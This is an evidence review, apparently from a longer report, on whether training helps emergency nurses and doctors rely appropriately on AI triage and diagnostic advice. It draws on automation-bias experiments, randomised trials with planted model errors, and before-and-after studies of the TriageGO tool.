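Telling people about a model's error pattern takes less effort than giving them practice, and it sometimes works. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested short descriptions of how an AI model performed on particular kinds of case, with 225 participants who judged fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the model's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was better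 than they were. This supports teaching nurses specific facts about the installed tool, such as which patients it tends to under-triage.

Information about false alarms can also change how people feel about a system. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) compared two equally accurate versions of an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails, one designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. People judged the two versions' accuracy very differently. Preparing people for the assistant's mistakes made them more willing to accept it, but the experiment did not measure whether they became better at telling real requests from false alarms. A nurse who has learned to expect false alarms might become more tolerant of them or begin to ignore them.

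In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly assigned lay people to different short tutorials on machine learning or to none. The tutorials varied in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the model participants would use. An interactive tutorial on that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves, but no tutorial changed the reliance of people who were bad at it.

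This is to be expected if people need to know a better answer before they can reject wrong advice. In that case, a new nurse may need clinical teaching before a lesson on the tool can help her.

A short lesson can also make some people worse at using advice. *Knowing About Knowing* describes an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, some after a tutorial that revealed the advice could be wrong. The tutorial made reliance on the advice more appropriate among people who had overestimated their own ability, but it could make reliance less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. An average improvement after a course could therefore hide nurses who use the tool worse than before. Comparing each nurse's scores from before and after the course would help to find them.

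### What may not carry over to nurses

In 2025 or 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Berlin comparison between warnings and practice, with nurses or with a current AI tool. The case for failure-exposure training therefore still depends on small experiments with older automation. Those experiments differ from triage in several ways, so the training's effect on nurses is hard to predict.

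The students in these experiments could find out when the aid was wrong. Skitka's participants had gauges that were always accurate, and the Berlin students could usually verify a diagnosis by opening two to four readings. Practice may teach a triage nurse to look more carefully, but she may do everything right and still not know whether a man with abdominal pain has a leaking aorta, because the evidence she needs isn't available at triage.

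Feedback was also much faster in the laboratory than it is in triage. When a Berlin student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and the student had to control the system by hand until the repair was right. A nurse who accepts a wrong category may never find out, so the course has to provide that feedback.

The experiments were also short. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance develops over months or years at work, while their experiments had to produce it in hours. They also tested people on the same day as the failure, so these experiments cannot show whether nurses would still check recommendations carefully months after training.

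Experience is not a reason to exempt senior nurses from the course. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and training did not help the professional pilots in the 2001 experiment. Nurses could still be more careful than the students and crowd workers, because they have clinical experience and are responsible for real patients.

The share of participants who followed bad advice also varied widely between experiments. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, between 20% and 75% of participants in the Berlin group's earlier studies followed a false diagnosis that came after a period of good performance, though the task and the kind of participant were much the same each time. A hospital can't use these percentages to predict how often its nurses will follow bad advice, and has to measure that itself.

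The Berlin experiments also do not show whether failure-exposure training causes under-reliance, because the researchers measured how thoroughly students checked and how often they followed false diagnoses, but not how often they rejected correct ones. Skitka's training experiment likewise measured only omission and commission errors. Trials with doctors have begun to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

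## Trials with doctors and medical students

Doctors who have taken a long course on AI still do worse when a language model gives them wrong advice. The main evidence comes from three randomised trials by researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan. Every doctor in these trials had already taken a course, and the researchers randomised other factors, such as whether the model's advice contained errors, so the trials cannot show whether the course helped.

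### The Lahore trials

In each trial, doctors worked through up to six written cases and received a percentage score for their reasoning. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of the first trial, lists what earned points: plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed them, the leading diagnosis and sensible next steps. The later trials also used scoring schemes designed by experts. A doctor could therefore choose the right diagnosis and still lose points.

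| When | Doctors | What the researchers varied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 58 | Access to GPT-4o | 71.4% with it, 42.6% without |
| June to August 2025 | 44 | Errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice | 84.9% with no errors, 73.3% with errors in three of six cases |
| 2026 | 72 | Accuracy signals beside ChatGPT-5.1's advice | 7.6 points higher with the signals |

The doctors in the 2025 error trial had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS says the first trial's course also lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI system is wrong. For the 2026 trial, doctors needed at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating the model's output. Few hospitals would give triage nurses that much time. The courses were also about language models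 such as ChatGPT, so they had little in common with a lesson on which patients an installed triage tool tends to under-triage.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has since appeared in *Nature Health*. After adjustment, doctors with access to the model scored 27.5 percentage points higher than doctors who had only conventional resources, and took about as long over each case. Yet the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. These doctors may have rejected some of its good advice or not asked it the right questions.

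The doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, so they would have done worse in those cases by always copying it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said that these cases contained warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. The doctors had difficulty telling which cases these were.

An earlier American trial without such a course found almost no gain from using a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported median scores of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without. The difference between the two trials is very weak evidence that the course caused the Pakistani doctors' large gain. The American doctors started from a much higher score, which left less room for improvement, and the trials took place in different health systems with different versions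 of the model.

### What planted errors did to trained doctors

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (journal version in NEJM AI, 2026), bears most directly on over-reliance. The researchers offered 44 doctors ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations, but for the other half the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Doctors could ignore the recommendations and use other resources. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

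The doctors who were given some wrong advice scored 14 points lower after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). They chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the doctors given wrong advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where it was wrong.

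The researchers attribute the fall in scores to automation bias, but that may be only part of the explanation. They compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given right advice, and had no group working without advice. A doctor who spots an error and ignores the recommendation still lacks the help that doctors in the other group received. In the first trial, doctors without a model averaged only 42.6%. The doctors and possibly the cases were different, so the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, but the lack of correct advice quite possibly explains some of the fall. A third group with no advice would have settled this.

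Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Doctors who never opened a wrong recommendation could not follow it, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger than the average. A triage nurse whose screen shows a category for every patient sees the wrong ones too.

The doctors in the Lahore trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or about 12 minutes each, while triage nurses in Shanghai had three to five minutes per patient. The trial's MedPath registry entry lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias, so the trial may understate how often people follow bad advice on a busy shift.

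### Why the trials do not measure the course

Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite the second Lahore trial as evidence that even training in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias. That is a fair reading, but the trial cannot show whether the 20-hour course reduced the bias, because it included no untrained doctors. The 22 doctors who received wrong advice in half their cases averaged 73.3%. Untrained doctors might have scored lower, which would mean the course helped, or about the same, which would mean it made no difference. They might even have scored higher, if the course made doctors too confident in the model.

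No published trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors or medical students to a course on AI or to no course, and then tested both groups with correct and incorrect AI advice. Such a trial would isolate the effect of training. Without one, a hospital can conclude from the Lahore results that attending a course does not prove competence and that it still has to test people afterwards, but not that courses fail.

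The Lahore courses also differed from the training that worked best in the laboratory, which included staged errors and afterwards told participants which ones they had missed. The Lahore courses instead gave practice in evaluating a model's output. A trial of the laboratory training with doctors could have quite different results.

### A lecture and a chatbot exercise for students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing teaching. Second-year medical students who had not yet worked on the wards attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

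Of the 185 students in the analysis, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The students who did worst at first gained the most. Part of that gain is to be expected, because a student with a very low first score has little room to fall and may do better on a second attempt anyway.

The students' ratings are more useful to a course designer than their scores. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the chatbot than students whose scores stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Asking nurses whether a tool influenced them will therefore reveal little about whether they relied on it wisely, and the nurses need to see the right answer to judge that themselves.

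Hayden and colleagues suggest combining basic teaching on AI with case practice and a teacher-led debriefing. Their pilot cannot show that this works, because every student attended the lecture, leaving no comparison group. Without the lecture, the number of students who got worse might have been higher or lower than 26. The exercise also used a single case, so the results may depend heavily on what the chatbot got right about it.

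### Clinical experience and wrong advice

Studies of people without special training can show who needs it most. The best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch and colleagues, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first several suggestions were all correct. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists of every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When they were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, though the last group had only five radiologists.

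A larger Swedish study gives more detail on the effect of experience. For *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. They had 30 seconds to decide whether each showed a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with percentages that seemed to come from an AI system. The researchers had invented these percentages to point to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and the wrong one for three.

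Accuracy on those three photographs fell in every group.

| Clinical experience | Correct without advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors remained the most accurate, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by about as many percentage points as it reduced the students'. In relative terms, the students lost about half of their correct answers and the most experienced doctors about a third, which supports Hedman and colleagues' conclusion that the less experienced were more often misled. Both calculations use only three photographs, which were harder than the rest even without advice.

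The otitis results suggest that nurses with more clinical knowledge will get more answers right on their own, but may still abandon some of them when the tool disagrees. A triage course should therefore include practice with the tool's mistakes for senior nurses too.

An American study of autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a much sharper divide, but on far weaker evidence. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four children's records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never correct, while clinicians who had finished their medical training were correct 66.67% of the time. The published percentages imply that these results come from just ten decisions, with trainees correct in none of four and the others in four of six,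 so one different answer would have changed these percentages considerably.

The clinicians in the autism study were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. In the otitis study, participants were less confident about the three photographs with wrong advice than about the rest, but they were already less confident before they saw the advice, and seeing it did not lower their confidence further. A nurse who checks a recommendation only when she feels unsure may therefore not check the ones that have misled her.

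Individuals within a group can also differ widely, and the measured rate of over-reliance depends on who decides what counts as an error. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports on 51 people who labelled medical images with AI help. Their over-reliance rate was 15.6% when judged against the original labels on 50 images, but 7.8% when judged against independent radiologists' verdicts on the 27 unambiguous images. The published counts suggest that roughly half of this fall came from correcting the labels of five images, and the rest from leaving out the ambiguous ones. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, people accepted the AI model's output when it had missed an abnormality. In triage, the equivalent would be accepting a low category for a seriously ill patient.

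Daily use of a tool may not correct these problems. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. If triage nurses have the same difficulty, a hospital cannot count on them to discover the tool's weaknesses from the patients they see.

### When doctors ignore good advice

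Most of these studies set out to find over-reliance. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), looked for both over-reliance ("misuse") and under-reliance ("disuse") in doctors who used AI systems as a second opinion. According to a summary by Bjelogrlic and colleagues, the study found that disuse was more common and more consequential than misuse, and that appropriate reliance was well below what chance would produce. *Calibrating Reliance* attributes disuse to self-anchoring, or holding on to one's own first judgement.

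Two other studies show how disuse can do more harm even when doctors are no more prone to it. One is the otitis study. In the other, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 questions each to 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

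The table covers the same cases as RAIR and RSR but counts the failures, so lower figures are better.

| Study | Doctor wrong at first, AI right: doctor stayed wrong | Doctor right at first, AI wrong: doctor became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | 746 of 1,530 (49%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 61 of 171 (36%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In both studies, doctors ignored good advice and followed bad advice at similar rates. But because most of the advice was good, they had many more chances to make the first error. In each study, they kept a wrong answer despite good advice about four times for every time they gave up a correct answer because of bad advice. A course that addressed only over-reliance would not have prevented most of these errors.

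The Swedish figures need some caution. The counts imply that participants were right 78% of the time when the advice was right, but the paper reports 83% elsewhere. Even if the whole difference came from missed corrections, about 500 would remain, nearly three times the 174. Participants also abandoned 284 correct answers that the supposed AI system had supported, so some of the other changes must come from inconsistency between two looks at a difficult photograph.

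In triage, missing a correction by rejecting good advice can be less serious than following bad advice. Seeing four patients slightly too early may matter less than leaving one patient with a torn aorta in the waiting room. But good advice can also warn that a patient is sicker than he looks, and a nurse who keeps her first category will leave him waiting too long. Cabitza and colleagues propose using their measure of appropriate reliance in clinicians' training, which would at least show clinicians when they make either error.

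### Changing the screen

If doctors make these errors after 20 hours of training, it may be better to change what they see, an approach the third Lahore trial tested. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw the recommendations alone. The others first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and then a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

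The percentage came from three language models of different families. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences explains the colours:

- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the doctor should look critically at the recommendation.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant complete agreement, though the usual warnings still appeared.

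Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be tiny or quite large. Because the same doctors received both the accuracy statement and the light, the trial cannot show which signal helped. The average over all six cases also does not show whether the signals made doctors reject errors more often, accept good advice more often, or both. This distinction matters because, in Lu and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, a second opinion beside every case made people reject more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

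The planted errors may have made the light seem more reliable than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendation, so three unaltered models could give a different answer. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, especially if the case is misleading or important information is missing. All three might then give the same wrong answer, and the light would show green. A triage tool has the same weakness if its warning signal is based on the same vital signs as its recommendation.

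In an invented example, a triage tool with such a light is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. The light turns red for 60 of these and for 90 of the 900 patients about whom the tool is right. The tool is wrong about 40% of the 150 patients with a red light, so they are well worth checking again, but the light does not turn red for the other 40 errors. Suppose nurses caught 40 of the 100 errors before the light was introduced. With the light, they check patients with a red light more carefully and catch 45 of those 60 errors, but they check the other patients less carefully and catch only four of the remaining 40. The total rises only from 40 to 49.

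Sources cited on the screen can have a similar effect. In the dermatology study, the model was right about 92.9% of the questions for which most of the doctors judged at least one source to be supportive, and 65.8% of the rest. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to the model's right one in 76.9% of cases when they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% when they did not. But when the model was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the model's answer, and in two of 25 when none did.

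Every doctor in that study saw citations, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how convincing the citations were. Doctors who were already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more favourably. The numbers are also small. Even so, a course for nurses who use a language model should include cases in which a genuine guideline appears beside a recommendation it does not support.

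Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard against unsafe AI advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could change their doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 glances on average, compared with 704), so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations only slightly more, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

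How useful the doctors rated an explanation bore no relation to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that asks nurses which version of a screen they prefer may therefore choose one they hardly read. Reviewing other experiments, Bjelogrlic and colleagues point out that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking a recommendation easier than accepting it. At triage, "pulse 128, entered at 14:05" would be easier to check than a bar chart of how much each input contributed.

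A hospital can also change when the recommendation appears. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Software can ensure that the nurse decides first for every patient by hiding the recommendation until she has entered a category, whereas a nurse who has only learned this rule in class can skip it on a busy night. However, she may then cling to her first answer, the habit that Cabitza and colleagues blame for disuse.

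A change to the screen reaches temporary staff and people who have forgotten the course, but the hospital usually depends on the manufacturer to make it. Staff also still need teaching, because a red light only marks a recommendation as doubtful, and the nurse has to work out the patient's category herself. The 72 doctors in Lahore had all had at least ten hours of training before they saw the signals, so the 7.6-point gain was on top of the effect of a course. Nobody knows whether untrained doctors would have gained more from the signals or misread them. A hospital group could find out by randomly assigning nurses to get the course, the signals, both or neither.

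## Evidence from triage nurses

A limited search of PubMed's open-access articles, arXiv and the web found no study of whether training changes how triage nurses respond to right and wrong AI recommendations. One may exist, because the search covered only the top results of a few queries and left out CINAHL (a large nursing database), Embase, Scopus and the trial registers.

Hong and colleagues searched far more widely for their review of 40 studies, using six databases up to November 2025 and a seventh up to April 2026. They asked which models researchers had used for triage, how well these performed, and what helped or hindered their use in hospitals. They did not ask about training, so the review is only weak evidence that nobody has studied it. Clinicians in the reviewed studies found technical charts burdensome and preferred plain-language explanations that followed clinical guidelines.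 They were also reluctant to trust tools that could not take account of a patient's non-verbal cues.

### What changed when nurses began using TriageGO

The main study of triage nurses working with an AI tool is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025). Three American emergency departments in one health system introduced the tool, TriageGO, at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared 83,404 visits in the 180 days before each introduction with 91,244 in the 180 days after. The counts in the table come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same data.

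| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses also changed which patients they put in each group. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that they assigned more older patients to the urgent levels and more young patients to the less urgent levels. Chest pain became more common among low-urgency patients, and shortness of breath became more common among high-urgency patients. Changes this large suggest that nurses were acting on the recommendations.

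Patients' median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. High-urgency patients who needed critical care reached it more than two hours sooner.

Putting more patients in levels 4 and 5 would be dangerous if many of them were critically ill, but Taylor and colleagues found that nurses using the tool were better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. The nurses seem to have triaged better on average with the tool than without it. This doesn't show how often they followed its mistakes, because triage can improve overall even if nurses often rely on the tool when it is wrong.

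The improvement may not all be due to the tool. The study did not compare these departments with similar ones that lacked the tool, and the periods before and after each introduction fell in different seasons. Covid-19 was still changing who came to emergency departments, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. They did not establish whether patients were healthier in the long run. Several of them had a financial interest. Jeremiah Hinson, a co-author who helped develop the tool, is entitled to royalties from it and works for a sister company of Beckman Coulter, which has also funded Taylor's research.

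The study can't isolate the effect of training either. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes the tool and its introduction but no course for the nurses. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* (Brooks, 2024), Hinson explains that the developers deliberately used information nurses already collected, so nurses could triage patients as they always had. They would therefore have needed little instruction to use the software. If they were also taught when to doubt it, the before-and-after comparison combines the effect of that teaching with the effect of the tool.

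Hinson also said that most hospitals using the tool let nurses go only one level above or below its recommendation. He didn't say whether the three departments in the study had this limit, and the economic analysis describes their nurses as free to diverge. Where the limit applies, a nurse who thinks a patient belongs in level 2 can raise the patient only to level 3 if the tool recommends level 4. Teaching her to spot the tool's mistake won't fully protect the patient unless she also has a way round the limit, such as calling a senior nurse who can change the level.

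### Why nurses who agreed more did better

Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses who often agreed with TriageGO generally performed better than the tool would have alone, while nurses who seldom agreed with it always performed worse than the tool. A manager might conclude that a course should teach nurses to agree with it more often.

An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose two nurses sort patients into "urgent" and "not urgent" without looking at the tool, which is right 80% of the time. One nurse sorts 90% of patients correctly and the other 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

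| | More accurate nurse | Less accurate nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and tool both right | 72% | 48% |
| Nurse and tool both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 56% |
| Nurse's accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The more accurate nurse agrees with the tool more often, although the tool has influenced neither nurse. If both began accepting every recommendation, the less accurate nurse's accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, but the more accurate nurse's would fall from 90% to 80%.

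Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that skill could explain their result. The high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, which also helped them decide when to follow the tool. These nurses' scores are a reason not to accept every recommendation. A nurse who accepted them all would perform exactly as well as the tool, so nurses who did better must have gained from their overrides.

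Each department also had its own version of the model, and a more accurate version would raise both agreement and performance among the nurses who used it. Nurses who saw more complicated patients might agree less and make more mistakes for that reason alone. The researchers judged performance partly by the outcomes that TriageGO was built to predict, which favours nurses who follow it. Because nurses saw the recommendation before entering a level, the records don't show whose decisions it changed.

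*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* tested a machine learning model against triage nurses at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. Both predicted whether each adult patient would be admitted. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the test covered 46,912 visits. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy.

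The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the TriageGO result. The Mount Sinai nurses gave a yes or no answer about admission, which leaves out how sure they were and what they had noticed. The researchers used a formula to combine that answer with the model's prediction, whereas a nurse using TriageGO can choose which recommendations to override. Nurses may add little when they only have a general impression that a patient will be admitted, and more when they have noticed something missing from the tool's data, such as grey skin.

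### What nurses in Shanghai intend to do

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai departments about their attitudes and intentions. The nurses rated three statements on each topic from 1 to 7, and the researchers then estimated how strongly the answers were related.

| Relation between answers | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Tool fits the work → favourable attitude | 0.48 |
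| Psychological safety → favourable attitude | 0.40 |
| Tool explains its recommendations → favourable attitude | 0.39 |
| Favourable attitude → intention to keep using the tool | 0.63 |

The first coefficient means that if two nurses differed by one standard deviation in how well they thought the tool fitted their work, but gave the same answers on safety and explanations, their attitudes would differ by about 0.48 standard deviations. Worries about errors and liability seemed to weaken the link between attitude and intention slightly, but the 95% interval for this effect included zero.

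The arrows show the researchers' unproven theory about what affects what. Each nurse gave all her answers in one questionnaire at one time, so a good mood might have raised all her ratings. A nurse who liked the tool might also have decided afterwards that it fitted her work.

None of the questions measured whether nurses could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Nurses might intend to keep using the tool whether they accept every recommendation or override it wisely. The effect of psychological safety on reliance is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues define it as feeling able to use, question or override the tool, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. A course that increased this feeling might lead some nurses to override more often and others to accept recommendations with less worry.

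Interviews can reveal misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss. One nurse told Mao and colleagues that all AI triage systems must classify patients by guidelines and scales, whoever uses them. That is true of rule-based software, but a learned model like the one in Jiang's survey can make recommendations that no written guideline supports. A nurse who mistakes such a model for a computerised guideline may think overriding it breaks the rules.

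### A simulation model of nurses' errors

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, used a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI system must be before nurses can safely rely on it. Leaving out the random variation, the model has two formulas:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

error = reliance × (1 − A)

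A is the system's accuracy, E is the nurse's experience and C is the complexity of the task. Each runs from 0 to 1, with E reaching 1 at ten years of experience and C running from low to high complexity. For a nurse with no experience and a complex task, a system that is right 70% of the time gives a reliance of 0.88 and an error rate of 26%. To get her error rate below 10%, the system has to be right about 89% of the time.

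Tajima fitted only the first two numbers in the reliance formula to data, which came from online workers rather than nurses. In three experiments, the workers used an AI model to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Tajima used nine averages from these experiments, seven of them read by eye from published graphs. The effects of experience and complexity are assumptions based on theory and earlier research.

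One of the studies behind the assumption about experience included nurses. Tajima reports that Kücking and colleagues asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct answer about tenfold, and incorrect ones reduced accuracy. People with more work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice. The study was not about triage or training, but it shows that whether AI advice is correct can strongly affect the accuracy of a group that includes nurses.

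The evidence is mixed on whether wrong advice affects experienced doctors less. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, it reduced experienced radiologists' accuracy less than beginners', but in the Swedish study of eardrum photographs, accuracy fell by a similar number of percentage points regardless of experience.

The error formula has a more serious problem, because it counts only wrong recommendations that the nurse follows. A nurse who ignored the system would have a predicted error rate of zero, however poor her own judgement. The table applies Tajima's formulas to 1,000 complex cases with a system that is right about 900 of them. It also shows how many right recommendations a nurse would reject if she rejected right and wrong ones equally often.

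| | No experience | Ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed (counted as errors) | 94 | 83 |
| Right recommendations rejected (not counted) | 52 | 151 |

By Tajima's measure, the experienced nurse makes fewer errors. If rejecting a correct recommendation also always led to an error, she would make 234 errors and the beginner 146. Real nurses don't reject advice at random, so these totals are no reason to prefer beginners. But the model can't be used to judge a course, because any course that made nurses more suspicious of the tool would appear to reduce errors. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, so 89% is not a suitable safety standard for buying a tool.

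### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An accurate alert doesn't necessarily improve the decisions of the person who receives it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review, reports that dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first emergency call. It also describes a promising test of machine learning on 108,607 past calls in Copenhagen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the approach on live calls in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When the model identified a suspected cardiac arrest, the system randomly either alerted the dispatcher or sent no alert.

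Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were already recognising most of these arrests, so alerts could not have raised the rate by much.

The model had flagged every call in the trial, so it was right about all 22 arrests that dispatchers missed in the alert group. Some alerts may have come too late, but dispatchers may have under-relied on others. They had some reason for doubt, since only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls, or about one in eight, were confirmed arrests. A course could explain that such an alert is still worth a quick question about the patient's breathing, because asking takes seconds and missing an arrest can be fatal.

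The dispatchers had clinical training. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, a later study of the same dispatch centre, describes them as registered nurses and paramedics. But Blomberg and colleagues randomised the alerts, not training in how to respond to them, so their trial can't show whether a course would have produced a larger benefit. The technology is also several years old. A newer model might raise fewer false alarms, but a hospital would still have to test whether its staff made better decisions with it.

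### What ordinary triage education achieves

Hospitals taught triage long before they had AI tools, but the research on that teaching is weak. *Training nurses to triage* (Gorick and Rai, 2024) reviewed 68 studies and found that many were of low quality, and that the courses and the ways of measuring their effects varied too much to compare easily. It recommends agreeing on a standard way to measure results.

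In *The first positive evidence that training improves triage decisions in Greece*, 36 emergency nurses took a 45-minute online course on a Swiss triage scale. They gave significantly more correct answers on a questionnaire about two weeks after the course than on the same questionnaire before it. Some of the gain could have come from having seen the questions before, and the study had no untrained comparison group. The questionnaire also didn't measure whether the nurses triaged real patients any better.

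Even a good course stops helping a department when the nurses who took it leave. Bahlibi, Tesfamariam and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of triage training on the knowledge application and practice improvement*, describe Eritrean hospitals that introduced a triage system in 2006 and trained their emergency nurses to use it. By their 2018 study, untrained newcomers had replaced most of those nurses. A hospital with an AI triage tool needs to train every new nurse as well as the staff who are there at launch.

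Some departments prepare nurses much more thoroughly. At Merano Hospital in Italy, triage nurses have at least two years' experience in critical care, take a two-day course on the Manchester system and then work under an experienced colleague, according to *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System*. The study did not test this training, so it can't show how much each part helps.

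The best evidence that training emergency nurses can help patients comes from HIRAID, an Australian patient assessment framework. Nurses use it to work through the patient's history and infection risk, red flags, assessment, treatment and tests, with reminders to communicate and reassess. It covers more than triage and doesn't involve AI recommendations.

*Methods and processes to develop and deliver a theory-informed education program* (Considine, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the teaching developed. In 2013, 38 nurses from five departments treated actors in simulated emergencies before and after a four-hour workshop. After the workshop, they were better at assessing patients and at recognising and escalating signs of urgency, and they reassessed patients more often. These changes in behaviour were observed only in simulation, and practice in the first round may have contributed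 to them.

Four Australian emergency departments introduced the framework in 2017 with online teaching, workshops and simulations. Afterwards, reviewers linked emergency nursing care to 8% of cases in which a patient deteriorated soon after leaving the department, down from 21% before. The study compared patient outcomes before and after the introduction, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

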